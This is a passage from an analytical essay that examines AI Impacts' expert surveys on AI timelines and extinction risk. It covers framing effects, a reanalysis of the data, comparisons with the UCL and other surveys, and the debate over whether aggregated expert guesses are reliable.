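Forecasts also differed with the format of the question when the milestone was the same. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities group gave 17 years (2040), and the fixed-years group gave 34 years (2057). The fixed-years format produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

Nobody has established why the two question formats give different answers. When asked for the probability of a milestone by a distant year, people who are unsure may choose a number near the middle of the scale, even if they would otherwise call the milestone likely by then. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%, which is also what some people answer when they have no idea. When asked for a number of years, people may instead start from the present and not adjust far enough.

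To combine the two groups' answers, the team had to put them into the same form. Each respondent, in either format, gave three points on a graph of probability against time, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The team fitted a curve to each respondent's points, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. For HLMI, about 1,700 curves, roughly half from each format, gave 24 years, or 2047.

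The curves are gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable parameters and so often miss one of the three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. But the averages barely changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through every point exactly.

Averaging the two formats is a bigger problem. It removes the error only if the formats bias answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and there is no evidence that they do. If researchers really expect 17 years, the combined figure is 7 years too long, and if they expect 34, it is 10 years too short. If both formats bias answers in the same direction, the right figure lies outside the 17-to-34-year range. The headline date also depends on how many people got each format. If the software had given nearly everyone the fixed-years questions, the date would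 have been close to 2057, even if researchers' views were the same.

A reader who sees only "2047" therefore can't see the disagreement. The 95% confidence band around the average curve doesn't show it either, because the band covers only chance variation in who responded, which is small with 1,700 answers.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that earlier waves showed that the answers depend on the framing, so her team has deliberately kept all the framings and points out the effect when it reports results. The team did so in its January 2024 summary, which says the HLMI and FAOL questions "got very different answers", and in the journal version, which lists framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. Grace also puts inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious weaknesses.

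The authors are open about the problem, and their reply concedes most of the objection. Grace claims too much in describing the use of several framings as a way to mitigate the sensitivity to framing. Asking in two formats lets readers see how much the format affects the answers, but not which answer to believe. The combined date is no closer to the researchers' real opinion unless the two errors happen to cancel.

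### The December 2024 reanalysis

On 16 December 2024, Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's authors, announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts published Adamczewski's report and plans to use his code for later waves, so the reanalysis was not an outside audit. He made the code public, so anyone can rerun the analysis with different choices, but nobody outside AI Impacts appears to have published a full reanalysis of their own.

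Adamczewski made four changes. He treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. He used the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. He replaced the gamma curves with the flexible ones, and he showed how widely individual forecasts varied. His table compares the results with those of the original method:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
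|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun puts FAOL in 2110, six years before the published date, and he doesn't explain the difference.)

The new 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published one for FAOL. Almost all of that change comes from combining the two questions, since Adamczewski reports that his method gives median years very similar to the originals when he keeps the questions separate. The new 80% date, 2103, comes from his switch to the median. It is earlier than the 80% date for either milestone alone, which could not happen if he had simply averaged the original curves. Under the original method, a minority who think full automation is very far off, or will never happen, can keep the average below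 80% for centuries, which is why the 80% date for FAOL is 2843. How extreme those forecasts are has little effect on the median. Adamczewski describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

He combines the two questions because he thinks readers will remember a single date whatever the authors do. He checked 20 articles that cite the preprint, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A combined date at least stops people from choosing the result they prefer. He also has a good answer to the objection that different questions need separate results. The original authors had already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so a consistent objector would have to separate those too.

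But this argument can also be used against both averages. Nobody was asked the question that 2073 is meant to answer, and the date falls halfway between two groups that disagree only because the groups were weighted equally. Adamczewski admits in a note that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. His combined date is a useful summary for people who will read only one number, and it is probably fairer than 2047 alone, but it is no better as evidence of what researchers believe.

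The framing gaps and the disagreement between individuals remain in the reanalysis, and his charts make the disagreement much easier to see. For 2048, a quarter of the individual forecasts put the chance of automation below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the forecasts cluster near zero and near 100%, with few near the average.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* took these charts to show that at least a quarter of the experts were 100% sure of automation by 2103, and doubted that such people were experts at all. The survey did not ask about 2103, which was 80 years ahead. The longest period in the fixed-years format was 50 years. Someone who gives a 90% chance within 50 years can end up with a curve that is close to 100% after 80, without having claimed to be certain.

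### Changes from one wave to the next

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. These shifts might be more reliable than the dates themselves because the wording stayed the same. If a question added 20 years to everyone's answer in both surveys, subtracting one date from the other would remove that error.

The shift also appears within a single question format, so mixing the two formats did not cause it. Grace and colleagues compared only the fixed-probabilities answers from each wave, after trimming the most extreme ones. The time to a 50% chance fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). Both falls are statistically significant, but the size of the FAOL fall is much less certain.

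The shifts still differ greatly in size between the two milestones. That would be odd if each wording just added a fixed number of years, but it makes more sense if the wording stretches the whole timescale. The forecasts put HLMI 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. For FAOL, they went from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%. On this reading, the two groups of respondents changed their minds to the same degree, and "about a third less time to go" describes the change better than either 13 years or 48.

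The match may be partly luck, because the two dates moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so noise could explain much of this. Keeping the wording the same does not guarantee a reliable trend, and a shift deserves more trust when it appears in the answers to both questions.

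The respondents also changed, because the 2023 survey added four venues. These supplied about 42% of the sample, and in the comparison of venues their FAOL date differed by 6.3 years from that of the NeurIPS and ICML authors. Adding them should therefore have moved the combined FAOL date by roughly 2.6 years (0.42 × 6.3). Even if that shift was entirely toward an earlier date, it would explain only about 3 of the 48 years. For HLMI, the effect is about a month.

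Dropout does not explain the shift either. Far more people abandoned the survey in 2022, but in both waves about 62% of respondents gave a usable answer on HLMI and about 28% on FAOL. For 2023, the team changed how it recorded "never" answers, from the latest year anyone else had given to 100 million years. If this had any effect, it made the 2023 dates later, so it cannot explain why they became earlier.

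The venue comparison cannot rule out a change in who was willing to respond. Researchers impressed by the release of ChatGPT may have become more willing to take a survey about the future of AI. That would make the average date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind, and it would affect all six venues alike. To rule this out, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers of people who took the survey in both years.

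## What other surveys of AI researchers found

Other teams have surveyed AI researchers using their own questions and mailing lists, so their results provide an independent check on AI Impacts' findings. One result seems to directly contradict the 5% median. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk.

### The University College London survey

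The UCL team ran its survey in June and July 2024 and published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. A year later, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) described the survey's method and what respondents said about their worries.

The team started with 43,325 papers posted to a large preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, offered no payment, sent two reminders and analyzed 4,260 responses. The team's list included specialists in vision and language, whom AI Impacts reaches only if they also publish at the six venues it samples from, as well as social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it.

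Most of the questions offered a list of answers, but one was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and first tried sorting them with topic-modelling software, which didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and coded every answer by hand, using up to three categories for each. Karanam, the primary coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report testing whether a second coder would have sorted the answers the same way.

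The figure for existential risk is 3.4%, or about 126 people. It ranks sixteenth on the list, behind worries such as malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). No single worry dominates, partly because the categories are so narrow.

Several related categories also overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. The UCL team counted "disempowerment" separately (1.0%), although AI Impacts' extinction questions include it. "Alignment and control" accounted for 4.0% of answers, "advanced AI" for 2.0% and "safety" for 1.6%. If no answer fell into more than one of these five categories, together they would make up 12% of answers, more than any single category on the list. But the everyday worries can be merged too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. Even with all five categories combined, at least 88% of respondents wrote about something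 other than advanced AI escaping control or ending humanity.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in "AI safety". They conclude that researchers see AI largely as a "normal technology", a phrase they borrow from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and that policymakers should work on risks the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. The survey is good evidence of what worries researchers most. But the advice to policymakers also depends on the assumption that a risk can wait if few people put it first, which answers about personal worries can't establish. Karanam is a little more guarded, noting that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about alignment or control.

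The UCL data also bear on Thomas Dietterich's complaint that AI Impacts makes respondents assume HLMI will exist. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, and "inevitable" is stronger than "will at some point exist", but Dietterich is evidently not the only researcher who doesn't take HLMI for granted. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Asking everyone to assume HLMI may therefore lead doubters to give more worried answers than they otherwise would.

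### AI Impacts' criticism of the UCL survey

In its FAQ, AI Impacts grants that the UCL survey was 53% larger than AI Impacts' own 2023 wave but says the UCL methodology appears worse "in most relevant ways". Grace lists a 4% response rate, a population that the authors chose themselves and did not make transparent, the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys, and no reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She wrote this in October 2025, before the 2026 paper, and readers can now use that paper to check most of these points.

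O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, not 4%. They count everyone who started the survey, while the lower figure counts only the responses they analyzed. Neither is wrong, but a fair comparison has to count the same thing on both sides:

| What counts as a response | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 17.7% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 14.4% |
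| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 15.0% |

(The AI Impacts percentages leave out addresses that bounced. The UCL paper doesn't say how many did, so its true rates are probably somewhat higher.)

AI Impacts had at least twice the response rate in every comparison, and a low response rate leaves more room for bias. Still, the 3% finding would hold even if the bias were large. If researchers who worry most about existential risk had been only half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6%. If they had been a third as likely, it would still be under 10%. Bias of this kind could easily shift the 5% median, but 3% is so far from one half that these researchers would remain a small minority.

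The figures in the charge about exclusions are correct. The team dropped 1,058 of 5,318 completed surveys (19.9%). The paper's stated reason is that the team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Perhaps the software counted people who clicked "no" as having finished, in which case they had no answers to discard. A consent rule also has no obvious connection with opinions about extinction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts excluded a larger share, 23%, in its 2024 wave, when it received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

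The 2026 paper answers much of the criticism about transparency by giving the categories, the dates and the size of the random draw. It doesn't explain how the team found the email addresses, or whether the 43,325 papers were all the papers in the four categories. The authors call their approach "purposive, convenience sampling". AI Impacts' rule of inviting everyone from six named venues is easier to reproduce.

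Grace's last point is valid. The UCL team didn't pay respondents or compare them with non-respondents, and says only that "some self-selection bias" can be assumed. A survey on responsibility and public voices in AI may well appeal to researchers who already care about present social harms, just as a survey on the future of AI may appeal to people who worry about that future.

The UCL team has not answered the charges one by one. A footnote in its 2026 paper only calls Grace's FAQ "an interesting response" on the methods of both surveys. The team's own objection to AI Impacts is about framing. It argues that the 2023 survey treated researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" in the field. The second claim is unfair to the published results, which show answers ranging from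 zero to very high numbers. The survey also allowed other ways of expressing concern, since about half of the respondents rated more everyday worries as well. The objection about privileged access is better, and it applies to every survey that collects forecasts from researchers.

### Greatest worries and probabilities

The two surveys asked different questions. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and, without contradicting herself, name the fake videos already circulating before an election as her greatest worry, because they are certain, close at hand and easy to picture. The 3% figure would refute the 5% median only if people named as their greatest worry anything to which they gave a probability of 5%.

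Both patterns also appear within a single sample. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 wave, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next thirty years in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, thus ranked their worries much as the UCL respondents did.

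In October 2026, the publication Cybernews found something similar in a survey of 103 people who, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named structural effects such as the concentration of power, ahead of alignment problems. Yet more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. With so few respondents, each of these shares could be off by nearly ten points, but asking people to name the main danger clearly gives a different picture of their views than asking them how likely a catastrophe is.

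The UCL and AI Impacts results are still somewhat hard to reconcile. Many AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but hardly anyone in the UCL sample mentioned such an outcome when asked for their greatest worry. Someone who firmly believed the chance was that high might be expected to mention it. This could be because people don't worry in proportion to probability times severity, and easily put aside a danger that is decades away. But the answers would look the same if many researchers held their percentages loosely, so the UCL result gives some support to the suspicion that a typed "10" often isn't a considered belief.

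### Surveys with closer wording

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a late 2019 survey that followed up the 2016 wave of ESPAI. The survey predates ChatGPT and regular news coverage of AI risk. Its respondents' median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The medians of 2% and 5% make the two surveys look further apart than they may be, because respondents tend to give round numbers and the median jumps from one to the next. If the share answering 5% or more had been nine or ten points lower in 2023, AI Impacts could also have got the 2019 result of 2%. Modest selection bias, a different year or a different team might account for a shift of that size. The 2019 result is therefore a reason not to treat 5% as a fixed fact about the field, but it doesn't undermine the finding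 that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which AI Impacts has not reported doing for its later waves. The year by which this group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Still, asking the same people twice is the right way to tell a change of mind from a change in who responds, and their answers gave no sign that forecasts were getting earlier. Researchers the team first contacted in 2019 gave forecasts broadly similar to those from 2016.

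In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% of the natural language processing researchers who responded agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents did not have to give a percentage, so this result can't come from people who enter "5" when they mean one in a million. The survey also covers language specialists, who are thinly represented at the venues AI Impacts used. However, "plausible" has no fixed meaning, and some people would use it for a chance of 1%. Most respondents did not agree, even though a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is a lower bar than extinction.

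The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the most precise wording of these surveys because it separated literal extinction from other catastrophes and set a date, 2100. Its AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. AI Impacts' closest question, Question 3, covers a similar period but adds permanent disempowerment, and its median was 5%. The two medians are consistent. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38%, about an eighth of the specialists' figure. The trade magazine IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, reports the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent" but omits the superforecasters' figure, which is the most useful part of the result.

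The superforecasters have a record only on short-range questions, and nobody has one on extinction, though people who think AI researchers are poor forecasters will prefer the superforecasters' lower number. That number doesn't necessarily reflect a general belief that AI will stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters on a 2026 panel expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. This shows that forecasters can expect faster progress than specialists do, although the panel came four years after the tournament and so can't show what the earlier group was thinking.

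Surveys from 2025 and 2026 each define the bad outcome differently, so they add less evidence than the same number of comparable surveys would. MIT surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, and they judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But IDM explains that the threshold for a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Those figures are therefore not comparable to AI Impacts' 5%.

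The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used wording closer to AI Impacts' when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. AI Impacts' extinction questions accept only a number. Some of the people who answered 5% might have said that too little is known if the questionnaire had offered that option.

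AI researchers express optimism when asked about benefits, which the risk figures alone don't show. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this survey more robust than AI Impacts'. AI Impacts' respondents also combined concern about risks with optimism about benefits in 2023.

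### The fourth wave of ESPAI

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. Portfolio gives the main results, which the table compares with those of the third wave. The combined figures for 2023 are derived from the published results for each question.

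| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analyzed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2116 | 2098 |
| Question 1, median | 5% | 10% |
| Question 1, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Three extinction questions combined, mean | about 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Three extinction questions combined, share giving at least 10% | about 46.5% | 51% |

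The median on Question 1 doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion moved much less. In 2023 the median was already close to the point where a small shift in answers would raise it to 10%. Across all three extinction questions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose by four or five percentage points, and the mean rose by about a tenth.

The smaller change is probably more than random error. A rise of 4.5 points is nearly three standard errors with samples of this size, assuming AI Impacts assigned the three questions in the same proportions as before. But the rise could reflect a change in who responded rather than a change of mind. The response rate fell by a third, and if researchers who would answer at least 10% had become 1.2 times as likely to take part, relative to the others, that alone would account for the rise. AI Impacts' team also thinks that researchers at the leading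 AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Counted from the year of each survey, the expected wait for HLMI fell again, from 24 years to 18 (25%), and the expected wait for FAOL fell from 93 years to 74 (20%). The two groups of respondents had also shortened their waits by similar proportions between 2022 and 2023, when both fell by about 35%. This similarity makes the direction of the trend easier to believe than either of the dates.

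Researchers were more concerned but disagreed about what to do. Of the 2024 respondents, 34% said a faster global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Alliancy reported that in the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Some of the difference between the surveys may reflect news from the almost two years between them, since AI Impacts' data were more than 18 months old when published, but the samples and questions differ too much to measure this effect.

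None of the critics quoted in Scientific American appears to have responded to the 2024 results so far. Their objections would apply almost unchanged, because AI Impacts kept the same venues and extinction questions. The objection about non-response is now stronger, because nine in ten of the invited researchers are missing from the results.

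## Whether untested guesses are worth collecting

Even if every AI researcher had answered AI Impacts' survey and its wording were faultless, the opinions it measured might still be a poor guide to what will happen, because researchers have no past cases or tested theory to base their numbers on. Some people who publish such numbers accept this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

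### No analysis behind the answers

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and that he would rather "fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit". He is clearly right that they don't do such an analysis during the survey, which takes about 16 minutes and covers many other subjects. They could have done it beforehand, but only 10.3% had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents open-response questions, but the published medians give carefully reasoned answers and quick guesses the same weight.

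Grace hardly disputes this. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that "urgent more dedicated analysis" is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. She and Dietterich therefore want much the same next step, but he thinks the survey focuses on how much to worry at the expense of that analysis, while she thinks the answers are a reason to do it.

More analysis might not settle the numbers, though. The AI specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament debated for months and wrote out their reasons, and the middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%. But other people can examine and challenge those written reasons, whereas a questionnaire's median of 5% comes with no reasons to examine.

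### The record of earlier predictions

When the 2023 results made headlines, the philosopher Émile Torres encouraged people not to panic, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Émile Torres weighs in on superhuman AI panic* (2024). The history of AI forecasting gives some reason for calm. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala were not hostile outsiders, as they worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

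Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date and sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this, because people develop good judgment on tasks that give them quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades.

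The study is better evidence that forecasters disagree than that they are wrong. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed counts as a failure, so the failure of all 15 such predictions can't show whether the other 80 were too early or too late. The study also covers only predicted dates, not the odds of extinction.

If researchers simply place human-level AI about twenty years away whenever someone asks, the expected wait should stay the same across AI Impacts' surveys. But the wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and only the last two surveys gave a wait near twenty years. Respondents were evidently reacting to something, presumably the progress of AI, though this doesn't show that they reacted by the right amount.

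### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most thorough version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They begin with the principle that when a state restricts what people may do because of a probability, it owes them an explanation of where that probability came from. Similarly, if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

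They then consider how a forecaster could provide one. The forecaster could count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. The forecaster could also derive the number from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its governance will develop. The only remaining basis is the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ by orders of magnitude.

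Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not tell governments whose judgment to trust on extinction, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over and exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects ordinary accuracy scores. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, scored with a common logarithmic rule, to show reliably that the first was better.

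That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters predict the same events, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the same rule, or about 1,000 if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. In principle, exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but their conclusion still holds because nobody has a thousand settled forecasts about events that resemble human extinction.

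The Forecasting Research Institute has since published some evidence on whether skill carries over. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They also write that anyone who uses such estimates should prefer those of expert forecasters to those of AI specialists, but the results give this advice less support. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and on four AI benchmarks the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

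The tournament is the essay's main example, but Narayanan and Kapoor also name AI Impacts' survey. They mention its non-response problem, question whether combining many forecasts makes them more accurate, and conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' aggregate numbers. Their demand for reasons applies even more strongly to the survey than to the tournament, because tournament participants had to explain their forecasts.

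Some of their other points don't apply to the survey. They argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the high end of their range, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can face an unlimited penalty, but AI Impacts doesn't score anyone. They also don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, or to forecasts of specific AI milestones, which they think people can make and check. The survey's 39 narrower tasks are largely of this kind. Respondents gave all but six of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so most of those forecasts can be fairly tested by 2033.

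### What averaging can remove

Grace and colleagues concede that there are "no established methods" for making these judgments well, and that when respondents give very different answers, few of them can be close to the truth. But they add, citing the journalist James Surowiecki, that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. In his best-known example, nearly 800 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was within about a pound of the true weight. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) likewise says that individual predictions are undoubtedly often wrong by many decades, but that their aggregate "may still be quite informative".

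Averaging worked on the ox because some people guessed too high and others too low. It can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If the two kinds of error are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* people is

√(shared error² + individual error² / *n*).

Suppose a milestone is 40 years away, and all researchers share a bias that makes their answers 15 years too early, perhaps because they all overlook the same obstacle. Each researcher also has an individual error, typically 30 years in either direction.

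| People averaged | What remains of the individual errors | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 15 years | 33.5 years |
| 100 | 3 years | 15 years | 15.3 years |
| 1,700 | 0.7 years | 15 years | 15.0 years |

Going from one person to 100 cuts the error by more than half, but going from 100 to 1,700, about the number who answered the HLMI question, barely reduces it further. The average of 1,700 answers is no more accurate than the average of five people with equally large errors but no shared bias (33.5 / √5 = 15.0). The 1,700 answers would average 25 years, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 years. That range looks precise but is far from the right answer.

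AI Impacts' survey certainly contains some shared error, but nobody knows how much. Everyone who gets the same question format is subject to the same framing effect, and the two formats produced dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart.

The tournament results also contain both kinds of error. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts removed a good deal of noise. It could not correct forecasts that were nearly all wrong in the same direction. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

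Narayanan and Kapoor expect the shared error in extinction estimates to make AI look too dangerous. One reason they give is that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it natural to think it could do so for the worse. This is plausible, although the Olympiad forecasts erred by underestimating AI. Faster progress need not mean a greater risk of extinction, but experts can evidently share errors that don't come from alarmism.

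### Two uses of the answers

The survey's results can serve as evidence about what AI will do or as evidence about what AI researchers think. Some objections damage only the first use:

| Objection | Weakens the survey as evidence about AI? | Weakens it as evidence about researchers' opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents did no careful analysis | Yes | No |
| AI predictions have a poor record | Yes | No |
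| People who expect AI to change the world become AI researchers | Yes | No |
| Worried researchers may respond more often | Yes | Yes |
| Answers depend on the wording | Yes | Yes |

The survey is meant to measure AI researchers' opinions, so reporting badly reasoned ones is not an error. If the field as a whole attracts people with strong beliefs about AI, the results should reflect those beliefs.

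Grace's first defense in the FAQ mainly relies on this second use. She writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, but the survey shows that it is false. Grace and colleagues cite a 2016 article in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar claim, entitled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

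The survey refutes the claim that nobody is worried, however strong the non-response bias. About 1,020 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who did not respond would have answered zero, those 1,020 would be about one in eighteen of the 18,459 with working addresses. Open letters had already shown that some prominent researchers were worried, and the survey shows that the concern extends well beyond the people who sign such letters.

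Grace goes further and says that the answers make a case for serious investigation. This treats them as evidence about AI, though only weak evidence, since researchers' worries would be no reason to investigate if they had no connection with the facts. Critics who deny any such connection must also accept that researchers' supposed lack of worry about extinction was never a reason for calm.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this modest use. If the estimates only signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant, they write, "so be it". But they doubt that numbers are a good signal, because people interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Asking experts whether the risk deserves serious study would convey the same message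 with less false precision.

### Guesses behind every policy

Grace's second defense is that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never writes down a number. She argues that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

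Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 0.1%, since half of 0.1% of $100 trillion is $50 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is assuming the chance is lower. The right decision is the same whether the chance is 5% or 10%. The survey's median of 5% would lead to the wrong decision only if it were more than fifty times too high. Respondents would have to share an enormous error for that to happen, but nobody can rule one out, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was less than a tenth of the survey's.

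Grace's claim that informed guesses are better has some support. On the tournament's settled questions, a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than superforecasters or specialists. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule helps predict extinction, which can't have a past trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the two bets are not equal, because only people who want the state to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. They therefore leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, and recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Their principle concerns the burden of proof, so no survey result could refute it. But a government that follows it will reject every measure that is worthwhile only if the risk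 is substantial, including the $50 billion rule if it has no other benefits.

They also go beyond the principle by claiming that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They promise to argue the point in a later essay. Someone can argue that a policy would raise a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but they need some idea of what causes it. The essay's authors consider the forecasters' reasoning about those causes no better than anyone else's speculation.

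## Funding, affiliations and the choice of topics

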